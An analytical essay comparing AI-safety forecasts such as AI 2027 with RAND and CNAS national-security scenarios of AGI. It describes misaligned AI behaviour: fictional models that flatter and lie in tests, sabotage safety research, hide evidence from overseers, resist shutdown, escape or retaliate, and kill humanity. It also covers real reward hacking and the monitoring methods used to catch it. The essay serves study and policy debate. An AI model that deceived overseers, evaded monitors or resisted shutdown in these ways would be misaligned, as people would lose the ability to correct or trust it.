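# National-Security and AI-Safety Scenarios of AGI Compared

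## The two kinds of AGI scenario and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive work at or above human level. Two communities, both mostly American, write scenarios about how such systems might arrive and what would follow. National-security analysts work at defence and security think tanks or in government and write for officials who have to plan for rivalry between states. AI-safety forecasters predict AI progress, mainly because they fear that advanced systems may escape human control.

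The forecasters' best-known text is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and two colleagues published in April 2025. It is a single story with dates and two endings, in which AI systems speed up AI research and then surpass humans at every task. On the national-security side, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, July 2025) describes eight possible worlds. It was written for RAND, a non-profit research organisation that has long advised the American government. RAND also runs "Day After AGI" tabletop exercises, which are moderated games where participants play senior officials facing an invented crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one such game, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI counts hundreds of simulations in all. The most recent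 of the main texts is *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. It examines how AGI could shift power between the United States and China.

Both labels are simplifications, and some authors belong to both groups. Eli Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027* and ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative, and the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks is lead author of a text on deterrence between states. Other work fits neither label well. *Advanced AI* (2025), which Özcan, Juijn and colleagues wrote for the Centre for Future Generations, describes five futures, one of them a plateau in capabilities. Some security writers reject the concept of AGI itself. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a Center Square commentary that CNAS reposted, dismisses the term as "arbitrary" and says it has no place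 in policy.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a date or probability attached so that it can be scored later, such as "There is a 40 per cent chance that AGI will exist by the end of 2030." A scenario is a connected account of how events could unfold, and its author need not think it likely. *Polyscene* (2026) describes a planning group that wrote a family of oil scenarios, ranging from producer states restricting supply to continued growth without a crisis. The planners could not have believed all of them, but they wanted an organisation that would cope with any of them.

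The literature on foresight uses "scenario" more broadly than this. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), a study of generative AI in the news, sorts scenarios into predictive ones (what will happen?), explorative ones (what can happen?) and normative ones (how can someone reach a given target?). RAND's eight worlds are explorative. Pavel and colleagues chose them for the size of their consequences, not their probability, reasoning that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify preparation. Rich Girven of RAND describes the aim of the Day After exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". *AI 2027* is closer to the predictive kind. It calls itself a scenario and "one of many possible futures", but its stated goal is "predictive accuracy", and it aims to let readers check years later who was right.

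The two kinds of text can therefore fail in different ways. If AI progress stalls, a forecaster who gave high odds to continued progress has made a measurable error. Pointing out that one of the RAND worlds did not come about does not refute it. A critic has to show that some step in it could not happen, or that the set omits a more important future, and Pavel and colleagues concede that their set is not exhaustive. Advocates recommend writing several futures to counter tunnel vision and anchoring, but the evidence that this works is mixed, according to *Polyscene*.

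The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' modal year for AGI at publication, and their medians were somewhat later, as they explained in a note of November 2025. The mode is the most likely year, while the median is the year by which the probability of AGI reaches 50 per cent. Someone who gives 2027 a 15 per cent chance, and every other year less, has 2027 as the mode but may still think AGI quite unlikely by the end of that year.

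The two forms also overlap more than their definitions suggest, because readers can use a forecast for planning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), RAND's April review of the field, advises officials to do so. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and the review recommends treating an early arrival of AGI the same way. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also compare their effort with the Taiwan scenarios that the American military games out.

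### What counts as AGI

METR's *AGI*, a primer by a non-profit that measures the capabilities of AI systems, traces an early definition of AGI to a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. The definition covered systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter instead used performance at "most economically valuable work" as the test. Others have defined AGI as a system that earns $100 billion in profits or raises world economic growth to 10 per cent a year.

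More evidence about what AI systems can do may not settle whether they are AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a 2023 dispute over a research team's claim to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Critics and supporters largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

The texts compared here differ in the same way. CNAS sets a fairly low bar, human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. Pavel and colleagues say a system must be able to perform any intellectual task that humans can. Sarma and colleagues require performance at or above human level on most economically valuable work across a wide range of domains. Kokotajlo and colleagues adopted a stricter test for their December 2025 forecasting model, under which a system must match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive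 tasks. Because this test is so strict, a lenient definition cannot explain why the AI-safety forecasters expect AGI early.

To illustrate the differences, suppose that a frontier laboratory (a company that trains the most capable AI models) finishes a model called Clerk in November 2029. Clerk does most desk work as well as an ordinary employee if a person sets the task and outlines the method. It falls short of the best specialists, retains little from one week to the next, and cannot carry out a research project from start to finish. The table shows how the definitions collected by Sarma and colleagues apply to Clerk.

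| Definition | What a system has to do | Does Clerk qualify in 2029? |
|---|---|---|
| Economic task completion | Perform most economically valuable work at or above human level | Yes, if physical work does not count |
| High-level machine intelligence | Carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human | Arguable, since many professions need hands |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks | No |
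| Cognitive equivalence | Match a well-educated adult across ten domains, including memory | No |
| Autonomous goal pursuit | Form and pursue complex goals without a human specifying the methods | No |
| Recursive self-improvement | Automate all or nearly all of AI research and development | No |
| Automated science | Conduct new research at expert level, from hypothesis to experiment | No |
| Transformative AI | Change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | Not yet |

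In 2029, two people could agree on everything Clerk can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because they define AGI differently. The choice of definition also affects how close current systems seem to AGI. On the test of ten cognitive domains, GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 per cent.

Forecasts of AGI can differ by decades depending on how it is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 but of the "full automation of labor" only by 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues explain this gap in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In their summary, they write that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, so the gap would reflect a belief about how slowly the economy absorbs machines. In their methods chapter,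 they list it among the effects of question framing, which would suggest that the answers are unreliable.

The RAND texts use the 2047 date for different milestones. The review's summary describes high-level machine intelligence as machines outperforming humans at every task, while a later chapter uses the definition in the table above, machines performing most professions at the level of a typical human. Language models drafted most of the review's prose, and the researchers checked it. Pavel and colleagues cite 2047 as the date for machines automating all human tasks. A reader who sees the date in a briefing may want to ask which milestone it refers to.

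Much of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on terms. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about dates and risks.

### Capability, deployment and social change

Part of the remaining confusion comes from predictions about different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages:

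- **Capability existence:** a system with a given capability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that developed it.
- **Operational deployment:** organisations have built the capability into widely used products or workflows, but broad effects on society have not yet appeared.
- **Onset of societal transformation:** AI begins to have measurable effects, at a significant scale, on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics.

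Clerk reaches the first stage in November 2029. For a year the laboratory uses it only for its own work, a practice called internal deployment, because the security team fears theft. Sales begin in 2031. Insurers, law firms and ministries then spend years connecting it to old databases, settling who pays for its mistakes and persuading staff to rely on it. It becomes routine in most offices only in 2036. National statistics on productivity and employment stay within their usual range until 2046. A computer scientist who predicted "AGI by 2030", meaning economic task completion, and an economist who predicted "no large effect before 2045" were both right. Sarma and colleagues offer a nearly identical pair of predictions and note that computer scientists typically forecast the first stage and economists the last.

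Both can be right, but they may not be, because the framework does not specify how long the gaps last. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A capable enough system might also shorten the gaps by helping with its own deployment. If Clerk itself could connect the old databases and train the staff, the economist might be wrong by 2035.

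Security planners would act too late if they waited for the last stage. If Clerk is good at finding software flaws and a foreign intelligence service copies it in 2030, the service could break into power grids while most offices are still years away from using the model. Sarma and colleagues therefore tie safety and security measures to the first stage and let labour and education policy follow economic effects. The example also shows that the third stage can begin before the second, which is a weakness in the scheme. A successful attack on a power grid is a measurable effect on national security, and such effects belong to the third stage.

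Such distinctions influenced what people recommended in RAND's exercises. In the game that Predd and colleagues describe, American intelligence reports that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and an American company then claims to have reached it already. Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who believed that the first country to possess AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures.

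### Beyond AGI

Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best humans in every cognitive field, though definitions vary slightly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), for example, requires superiority at "nearly all cognitive tasks". Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. It is fast if a successor to Clerk surpasses every human expert in 2031, and slow if that takes until 2055.

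An intelligence explosion is a fast takeoff caused by AI systems automating AI research, so that each improvement makes the next one quicker to find. Pavel and colleagues use the phrase more loosely, for a moment when AI raises productivity so much that innovation accelerates across many domains. The two meanings are distinct because drug discovery or engineering could speed up a great deal while AI progress stayed at its old pace.

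Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, adds the condition that regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible, and it treats misalignment as making this outcome more likely. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) objects that much of the literature conflates the two and seldom explains what control is.

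Misalignment and loss of control can each occur without the other. A programming model that fakes test results because faked results earned it high marks in training is misaligned, but its developers keep control if they notice and retrain it. Conversely, a government might hand its tax, payment and supply systems to AI models that do exactly what it asks, until no official remembers how to run those systems and switching off the models would cause a famine. METR counts both this passive surrender of oversight and cases in which a system actively undermines the people in charge as loss of control.

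Bengio and colleagues report that expert opinion varies greatly on how likely any of this is. CNAS lists "large-scale misalignment or loss of control" as one of five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China. In *AI 2027*, the choice between the two endings depends on this danger.

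## AI 2027 and the AI-safety forecasters' case

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on OpenAI's governance team, where he wrote internal reports on how a race to AGI might unfold. He left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He then founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit, to produce a sequel to a scenario he wrote in August 2021. He and his co-authors acknowledge that the earlier scenario got many things wrong, but in it he predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

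The sequel, *AI 2027*, follows an American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, both fictional to avoid singling out real companies. OpenBrain sets off an intelligence explosion by using its AI systems to do AI research. Within about two years, its staff can no longer tell what their best system is trying to do, but they believe they have to keep using it.

### The story up to the committee's vote

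In AI 2027, companies begin selling AI agents in mid-2025 that can order a meal or add up a month's expenses, though they often bungle the job. Specialised coding agents do better and sometimes save programmers days of work. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, to beat its American competitors and DeepCent. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 lets the company make as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would otherwise make in a week and a half. AI 2027 calls this ratio the AI R&D progress multiplier. It covers the whole research process, including the wait for experiments to finish, but excludes gains from buying more computing power.

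China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and DeepCent is roughly six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese leadership starts to merge the country's AI research into one collective under DeepCent and builds a secure data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear plant. Its intelligence services also plan to steal OpenBrain's model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model. They expect to succeed only once, so they must choose between stealing Agent-1 and waiting for a better model.

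In the AI 2027 scenario, the fictional US company OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2 in January 2027 that triples the pace of algorithmic progress. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. OpenBrain keeps the model in-house and tells only a small circle of staff and officials what it can do. In February, Chinese operatives use an insider's credentials to copy the model's weights in fragments from about 25 servers in under two hours. The President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, the leading Chinese AI company, but they do little damage. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

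Thousands of copies of Agent-2 then help OpenBrain make two breakthroughs. The first, which AI 2027 calls "neuralese", lets a model carry its reasoning forward as long lists of numbers, where earlier models had to write it out as text that people could read. The second is a training loop in which the company uses a lot of computing power to get better answers from a model than it would normally give, trains a new model to reach the same answers with much less, and repeats the process. In March 2027 these methods produce Agent-3, which codes better than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed.

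By June most of OpenBrain's human researchers have nothing useful to add. In July the company announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheaper version, Agent-3-mini. In August the White House draws up plans to give rival companies' data centres to OpenBrain and asks the Pentagon to prepare strikes on Chinese ones. A much smaller group of officials considers what to do if an AI system goes rogue. China, which is losing the AI race, is interested in an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats fail.

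Agent-4 arrives in September and is better at AI research than any human. The table shows how quickly the models improve and how AI 2027 describes each model's alignment.

| Model | First appears | Progress multiplier | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | 1.5 by early 2026 | Often flatters researchers, and lies in a few rigged tests |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 | Mostly aligned, with some flattery |
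| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4, then 10 by June | Misaligned, but not plotting against the company |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50 | Misaligned and willing to scheme against the company |

Agent-4 is driven to continue AI research, gain influence and avoid shutdown. It does not try to escape. OpenBrain will trust it to design the next system, Agent-5, which it plans to make loyal to Agent-4. Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, notices that some of its safety research improves when researchers add random noise to the model, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also pick up thoughts of deception and takeover during unrelated tasks. Each anomaly could have an innocent explanation. The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, but DeepCent is only two months behind.

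In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, foreign governments demand a pause, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their colleagues reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give away America's lead. The committee splits 6–4, and the scenario has two endings, one for each way the vote could go.

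### The Race and Slowdown endings

In the AI Futures Project's Race ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running after a few quick fixes remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 around a single goal, making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins the committee's confidence by giving it good advice and keeping alarming evidence from it. In November 2027 China's leader, frightened by his researchers' case that AI systems are misaligned, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that America should not stop while it is winning, and he agrees.

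In the AI 2027 scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have a plausible chance of controlling their future. During 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both countries build robot factories in special economic zones, where AI systems do the planning and the usual regulations do not apply. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace deal in which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them and serve both nations, but it actually serves the two misaligned systems that designed it. Poverty and most diseases disappear, and people relax. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly all the remaining humans with biological weapons because they are in the way of its expansion.

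The AI Futures Project's Slowdown ending starts with the opposite vote. OpenBrain locks the memory shared by Agent-4's copies, forcing them to communicate in English, and brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, who isolate earlier versions of the model and ask each the same questions. Because the versions cannot coordinate, they tell contradictory lies. From the contradictions, the team works out that Agent-4 had largely figured out how AI models work internally and was hiding the solution so that it could use it on its successor. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

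Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English, and nobody trains it to make that reasoning look good. It speeds up research only 20-fold, while Agent-4 could have reached 70-fold by then. Safer-1 is also still misaligned, but because people can read its reasoning, it cannot plot for long without someone noticing, and the team can test training methods and see which goals each one produces. This work leads by January 2028 to Safer-2, which is aligned. Safer-2 helps check Safer-3, which designs Safer-4, a superintelligence, in April.

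OpenBrain has given up its lead to do this. To protect the company, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him powers over private industry, to close the AGI projects of five American rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. China neglects alignment, and its system, DeepCent-2, secretly offers to betray its government in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 reports the offer to the White House, and the two systems agree on a treaty. Around 2030 a bloodless coup brings democracy to China, and a world government forms under obvious American control. AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee of ten to twenty executives and officials who control the AIs ever gives up its power.

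### How the authors built the scenario and what they claimed for it

Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote AI 2027 in chronological order, without aiming for a particular ending. They drafted the period up to mid-2025, asked what would follow, drafted the next period, and continued until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and repeated the process. The first ending they reached was the Race. They later wrote the Slowdown as a more hopeful branch. Kokotajlo and Lifland say in the notes that this was harder because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult position. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite the text in a livelier style.

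Five research supplements accompany the story. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander argues that they turn a "cool story" into a serious contribution to debate, and he complains that many readers missed them.

The compute supplement models how many AI chips the world will make and how many copies of a system a company could run on them. The figure of 200,000 copies of Agent-3 comes from this work and is based on the assumption that OpenBrain uses 6 per cent of its computing power to run them.

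AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning a system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AGI company does, much faster and more cheaply. It starts from METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model can complete at a stated success rate. Time horizons on coding tasks doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. The forecasters extended this trend and added time for the gap between METR's tasks and real engineering work. They assumed no pandemic or nuclear war, no deliberate slowdown and no significant disruption to supply chains. Their replacement model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), predicts full automation of coding some three to five years later than the original forecast did.

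*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) covers the period after the superhuman coder, which it assumes arrives in March 2027, as in the story. It estimates how long each further step would take human researchers alone, then shortens the estimate to allow for help from AI. Its median for the time from superhuman coder to superintelligence is about a year, with wide margins of error. In the Race ending, AI systems can do all AI research at a superhuman level by August 2027, and superintelligence follows in December.

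The fourth supplement, AI Futures Project's *AI Goals Forecast*, lists goals that Agent-3 might end up with. It might follow its written instructions, what its developers intended, or a distorted version of either. It might pursue high scores for their own sake, or things that tended to accompany high scores in training, such as knowledge, power and resources, even where they no longer bring reward. Agent-4's mixture of drives is closest to this last possibility. The authors chose it because the story needed a specific hypothesis, and they stress that the literature contains no consensus on the question.

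The security supplement covers the theft of model weights. The forecasters grade OpenBrain's defences on a 2024 RAND scale, borrowed from the national-security side. In early 2026 the company is at the second level, which is typical of a fast-growing technology firm. Protection against a major state's intelligence services requires the fourth or fifth level.

*AI 2027* treats its scenario up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because that part mostly extends straight-line trends. For 2027, it considers it plausible that AI could go from research engineer to superhuman at everything up to five times faster or slower than depicted. Once Agent-4 appears, its authors are guessing at the strategy of something more capable than themselves, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. In an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*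 (2026), Lifland says the aim was to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. He says that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but that working through specifics is valuable even when the particular version is unlikely.

The authors hope the events they describe will not happen, and they reject the suggestion that they are trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. They think the vote to slow down is better than the vote to race, but they do not endorse many of the other choices in the Slowdown ending and consider its assumptions about alignment optimistic. They think several companies, notably Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like that ending, and they ask those companies to publish their own ten-page scenarios.

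### The argument behind the story

Most of the reasoning would survive a change of dates, companies or countries. It has four premises.

AI 2027 argues that AI systems can take over AI research, starting with coding. Coding is easy to train because tests show whether a program works, so a company can score millions of attempts automatically. Laboratories also have large stores of their own code and a strong reason to want the help. Deciding which experiments are worth running is harder to teach, since results take longer to arrive and there are fewer examples to learn from. OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional company, overcomes this by using its automated coders to build better training exercises. In one exercise, a thousand copies of a model receive a few hundred chips and a research problem, and are scored on how impressive their progress is. The argument does not require systems that are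 good at every human job, because skill at AI research is enough to produce the other skills later.

In AI 2027, automated research makes AI progress much faster. A company can copy a trained system hundreds of thousands of times, and the copies think faster than people and never sleep. The scenario assumes that progress grows more slowly than the workforce. The Agent-3 copies only quadruple the pace at first, and Agent-4's progress depends heavily on the supply of computing power for experiments. AI 2027 also predicts diminishing returns and, eventually, physical limits. Even so, progress becomes too fast for institutions used to working in months. At Agent-4's multiplier of 50, four years' worth of algorithmic progress happens in the month a committee takes to study a warning.

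The third premise is that human oversight falls behind. Developers cannot write goals into a model directly, so they write a document describing how it should behave, train the model to follow it, and judge from its behaviour whether the training worked. Suppose researchers ask a model whether a program it wrote runs and whether a new safety technique will still work on smarter systems. They can check the first answer in a minute and reward honesty, but they cannot check the second, so a sincere answer and a merely convincing one earn the same reward. After enough training of this kind, a model may be honest only where someone can catch it lying. If the number of detected lies falls, as it does with Agent-3, developers cannot tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying.

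In AI 2027, Agent-3's speed makes it harder to oversee. People need several days to check what it produces in one, so OpenBrain uses older, less capable models to monitor it. Agent-3 also reasons in neuralese instead of readable text, which removes evidence that might have exposed a scheme. AI 2027 acknowledges that misalignment will be much easier to notice, and the story more hopeful, if the first systems to automate AI research still think in mostly faithful English. As early evidence that the underlying problem is real, it cites OpenAI researchers' finding that models had cheated the scoring system during a training run. The researchers caught them partly because the models wrote "let's hack" in their reasoning.

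Rivalry then prevents anyone from stopping. Evidence of misalignment is likely to be ambiguous, while the disadvantage of pausing is obvious. OpenBrain's leaders are interested in suspending Agent-4 but see that DeepCent is two months behind. In the Slowdown ending, the Chinese leadership also suspects that its own model is misaligned but sees no way to slow down without falling further behind. The theft of Agent-2 matters to the argument about misalignment because it helps DeepCent stay close, which removes the months in which OpenBrain might have investigated. A government can therefore add to the danger by catching up, even if it never loses control of an AI system itself.

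*AI 2027* concludes that people will probably hand more and more power to a system whose goals they cannot verify. The system does not have to be hostile. Agent-4 has about as much concern for human preferences as most people have for those of insects. Agent-5 gains most of its power through decisions that looked reasonable to the people who made them, without having to break out of a data centre or hypnotise officials. *AI 2027* deliberately limits it to ordinary lobbying and office politics, and says the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. It presents this part of the story as cautious because it expects such a system to be far more persuasive than that.

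### Disagreement among the forecasters

Some readers who share the fears behind *AI 2027* find its story too optimistic. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit where *AI 2027* co-author Thomas Larsen once did safety research, published a section-by-section response, *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives one writer's view rather than the whole institute's. The writer agrees that the most likely outcome is the death of effectively all humans within about six years. The writer also praises the attention to AI systems that improve AI, but calls the Race the only realistic path and says the Slowdown relies on "wildly optimistic miracles".

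The MIRI writer objects that Agent-4 is too patient. The writer expects such a system to have read *AI 2027* and learned from it that an oversight committee might shut it down. It would therefore copy itself to outside machines in advance and prepare to retaliate if anyone tried. If a scandal broke, it could campaign for legal personhood, and countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia might take it in for the advantages it offered. *AI 2027* had already considered escape and judged it less likely, because the humans would eventually notice. A note to the full text lists reasons this judgment might be wrong. For example, Agent-4 might find it too difficult to align a successor, or capture might do it little harm if a company in a hurry applied only hasty fixes to the copies it still held.

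The response also questions whether leaders would react as the Slowdown requires. Presidents and party secretaries are used to managing people, so the MIRI writer expects them to ask for better supervision when they need a different kind of mind. If one country went back to a weaker model, the other would overtake it. If both paused, people who opposed the pause would take the models elsewhere. Even the Safer models' readable reasoning creates a risk, because a company that keeps choosing the models that seem safest may select for the appearance of safety.

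The MIRI writer expects more disorder than *AI 2027* does on several points. The leading American laboratories would stay close together, since researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish results. Secret models would not stay secret for long, because companies need to impress investors. China would be content to follow closely and would be less eager to use its best spies to steal weights. By August 2027 several AI agents would have tried to escape or lied to their operators, and almost nobody outside alignment research would care. The writer also argues that choosing the most plausible next step every time produces an unrealistically smooth story, with no wars, scandals or crashes to interrupt it. Such events delay progress more often than they hasten it, so the writer predicted that the scenario would seem too fast in hindsight.

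These differences affect when people would have to act. In the Slowdown ending, ten committee members can still rescue the situation by voting to slow down in October 2027, after Agent-4 exists. If the MIRI writer is right, that vote is too late, and the decision has to come before anything like Agent-4 is built. The writer thinks it plausible but unlikely that humanity has decades left, and also wants governments to plan for a long pause.

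The AI Futures Project later changed two of its assumptions in ways that bring it closer to this response. In its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain no longer dominates. Two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, enter 2027 only one month behind, reflecting the actual competition among several companies for the lead at the start of 2026. The other change concerns the shutdown of Agent-4, which simply succeeds in the original Slowdown ending. A commenter on the LessWrong version summarized the new premises as resistance by Agent-4 and a competent American government.

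With several strong competitors, one misaligned system can no longer take over unopposed, and a human government might benefit from their rivalry. But competition also shortens every company's lead, leaving less time to check a suspicious model. In both endings of *AI 2027*, rival countries' superintelligences settle their differences by bargaining, and at least one government does not understand what its own system has agreed to. Judging by a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, the newer scenario also seems to end in a bargain, in which humanity keeps the Earth and the AI systems take the stars.

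## RAND, CNAS and the national-security analysts' case

*AI 2027* gives the month in which its fictional AI systems surpass human researchers. National-security analysts are seldom so precise. They assume governments will have to make decisions about AGI without knowing when it will arrive, who will build it first or how well it will work, so they look for preparations that would still make sense if the first guess were wrong.

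RAND was working on the subject before *AI 2027* appeared. In *AI and Geopolitics*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) argued that nations could rise or fall depending on how they managed AI, and that governments needed new rules for it whether or not it threatened human survival. Four members of that team later wrote RAND's eight AGI scenarios with three new colleagues.

### RAND's eight worlds

Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Pavel's group aimed for breadth because Kokotajlo and others had already published detailed accounts of particular futures.

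Pavel and colleagues sort futures along two axes. The first is how centralised the development of AGI is, from a single country, company or small coalition to many separate developers. If AGI requires enormous data centres, few developers can afford it, but a breakthrough that cut the cost could let dozens of groups catch up. Government export controls on advanced chips tend to keep the number of developers down, while letting companies publish their model weights raises it, because anyone can then copy them. They chose this axis partly because policy can affect it.

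The second axis is who gains power. AGI could strengthen the United States, strengthen its adversaries, weaken both, or never arrive because someone stops its development. The experts the team interviewed disliked the simpler question of whether America would win or lose, since they expected mixed results. Combining these four outcomes with two levels of centralisation gives eight scenarios.

| World | Who develops AGI | Outcome | What happens |
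|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several actors | United States gains | America and its allies adopt AGI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips |
| Cold War 2 | Several actors | US adversaries gain | China draws level, and both powers build AGI into their armed forces |
| The Wild Frontier | Several actors | Both lose power | AGI becomes cheap and spreads to companies, criminals and political radicals |
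| The Corked Bottle | Several actors | Development halts | An AI disaster leads to a treaty, which both powers quietly evade |
| The New '90s | One leader | United States gains | American companies work closely with Washington and pull more than a year ahead |
| Authoritarian Advantage | One leader | China gains | AGI suits centralised rule, while unemployment and disinformation weaken America |
| The AGI Coup | One leader | Both lose power | AGI systems from a few hasty companies co-operate and escape human control |
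| Mushroom Cloud Computing | One leader | Development halts | China fears permanent inferiority and risks war to prevent it |

The outcomes describe how each country's power changes from what it was before AGI. In Cold War 2, the two countries end up roughly level, but this counts as a gain for China because the United States has lost its edge. Pavel and colleagues considered a fifth outcome, in which both powers gain on everyone else, but included it in the worlds where one of them benefits, though a planner in India or Brazil would probably have kept it separate.

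The "halt" label fits its two worlds loosely. By definition, AGI never arrives in them, so it has no effect on geopolitics. But in the Corked Bottle, a malfunction that damages critical infrastructure frightens governments into a treaty with international monitoring of data centres. The United States and China then both continue to fund AGI, but more slowly. The account of Mushroom Cloud Computing ends with China putting pressure on Taiwan and does not explain how the crisis ends AI development. Both are easier to understand as worlds in which states try to stop AGI.

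Mushroom Cloud Computing is the scenario with the fullest historical argument. Pavel and colleagues compare China's position with that of Japan in 1941, when Tokyo preferred war to economic strangulation. They also cite the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Stuxnet, a cyber operation against Iranian nuclear facilities, as evidence that states will take large risks to keep a transformative technology from a rival. Unlike prewar Japan, China has nuclear weapons and close ties to the world economy, which might restrain it. But the danger depends on what Chinese leaders believe AGI will do, so they could start a war over a system that would have turned out to be mediocre.

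### How RAND built and tested them

Each world consists of a short story followed by the assumptions behind it. The format draws on assumption-based planning, a method RAND researchers set out in 1993. A planner lists the assumptions a plan depends on, works out which could fail, and chooses signposts, which are observable events that would give early warning that an assumption is failing.

America gains in two of the worlds, the Coalition of Democracies and the New '90s. In the Coalition of Democracies, defence keeps pace with attack and widely available AGI helps ordinary organisations fight off cyberattacks, so governments can let it spread among allies. In the New '90s, AGI is much better at finding holes in software than at fixing them, so Washington takes direct control and decides against wide release. An official who hoped for either world would want to know whether each new generation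 of models was helping attackers or defenders more.

Cost similarly separates Cold War 2 from the Wild Frontier. If AGI stays as expensive as today's frontier models, only large companies and states can build it, and the United States and China crowd out the rest. If it becomes cheap, neither country can stop others from getting it. A steep fall in training costs would therefore be a signpost for the Wild Frontier. Pavel and colleagues set out the assumptions but do not give them measurable thresholds, so an official who wanted to use the scenarios as a warning system would have to set those.

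The team admits that some of its assumptions are weak. The Coalition of Democracies scenario assumes that technical leadership brings geopolitical advantage, but a country that follows closely behind might get most of the benefits. The scenario also depends on allies, because the United States does not control the whole chip supply chain and cannot deny chips to China on its own.

Dictators get poor information because their subordinates are afraid to bring bad news. In Authoritarian Advantage, AGI solves this by giving the Chinese leadership a loyal and truthful adviser. This requires China to have solved alignment, at least well enough to trust what its systems report, and Pavel and colleagues do not discuss that requirement. The leaders in *AI 2027* also think they have such an adviser, but it is deceiving them.

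Pavel and colleagues do treat loss of control as a possibility in its own right. Their AGI Coup scenario rests on four assumptions about the behaviour of AI systems and the people overseeing them, and they refer readers to *AI 2027* for more on how such systems might collude. Other security organisations have also taken up the subject. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), for example, is part of a project that surveys policymakers, military planners and technical experts about AI timelines and the probability of losing control.

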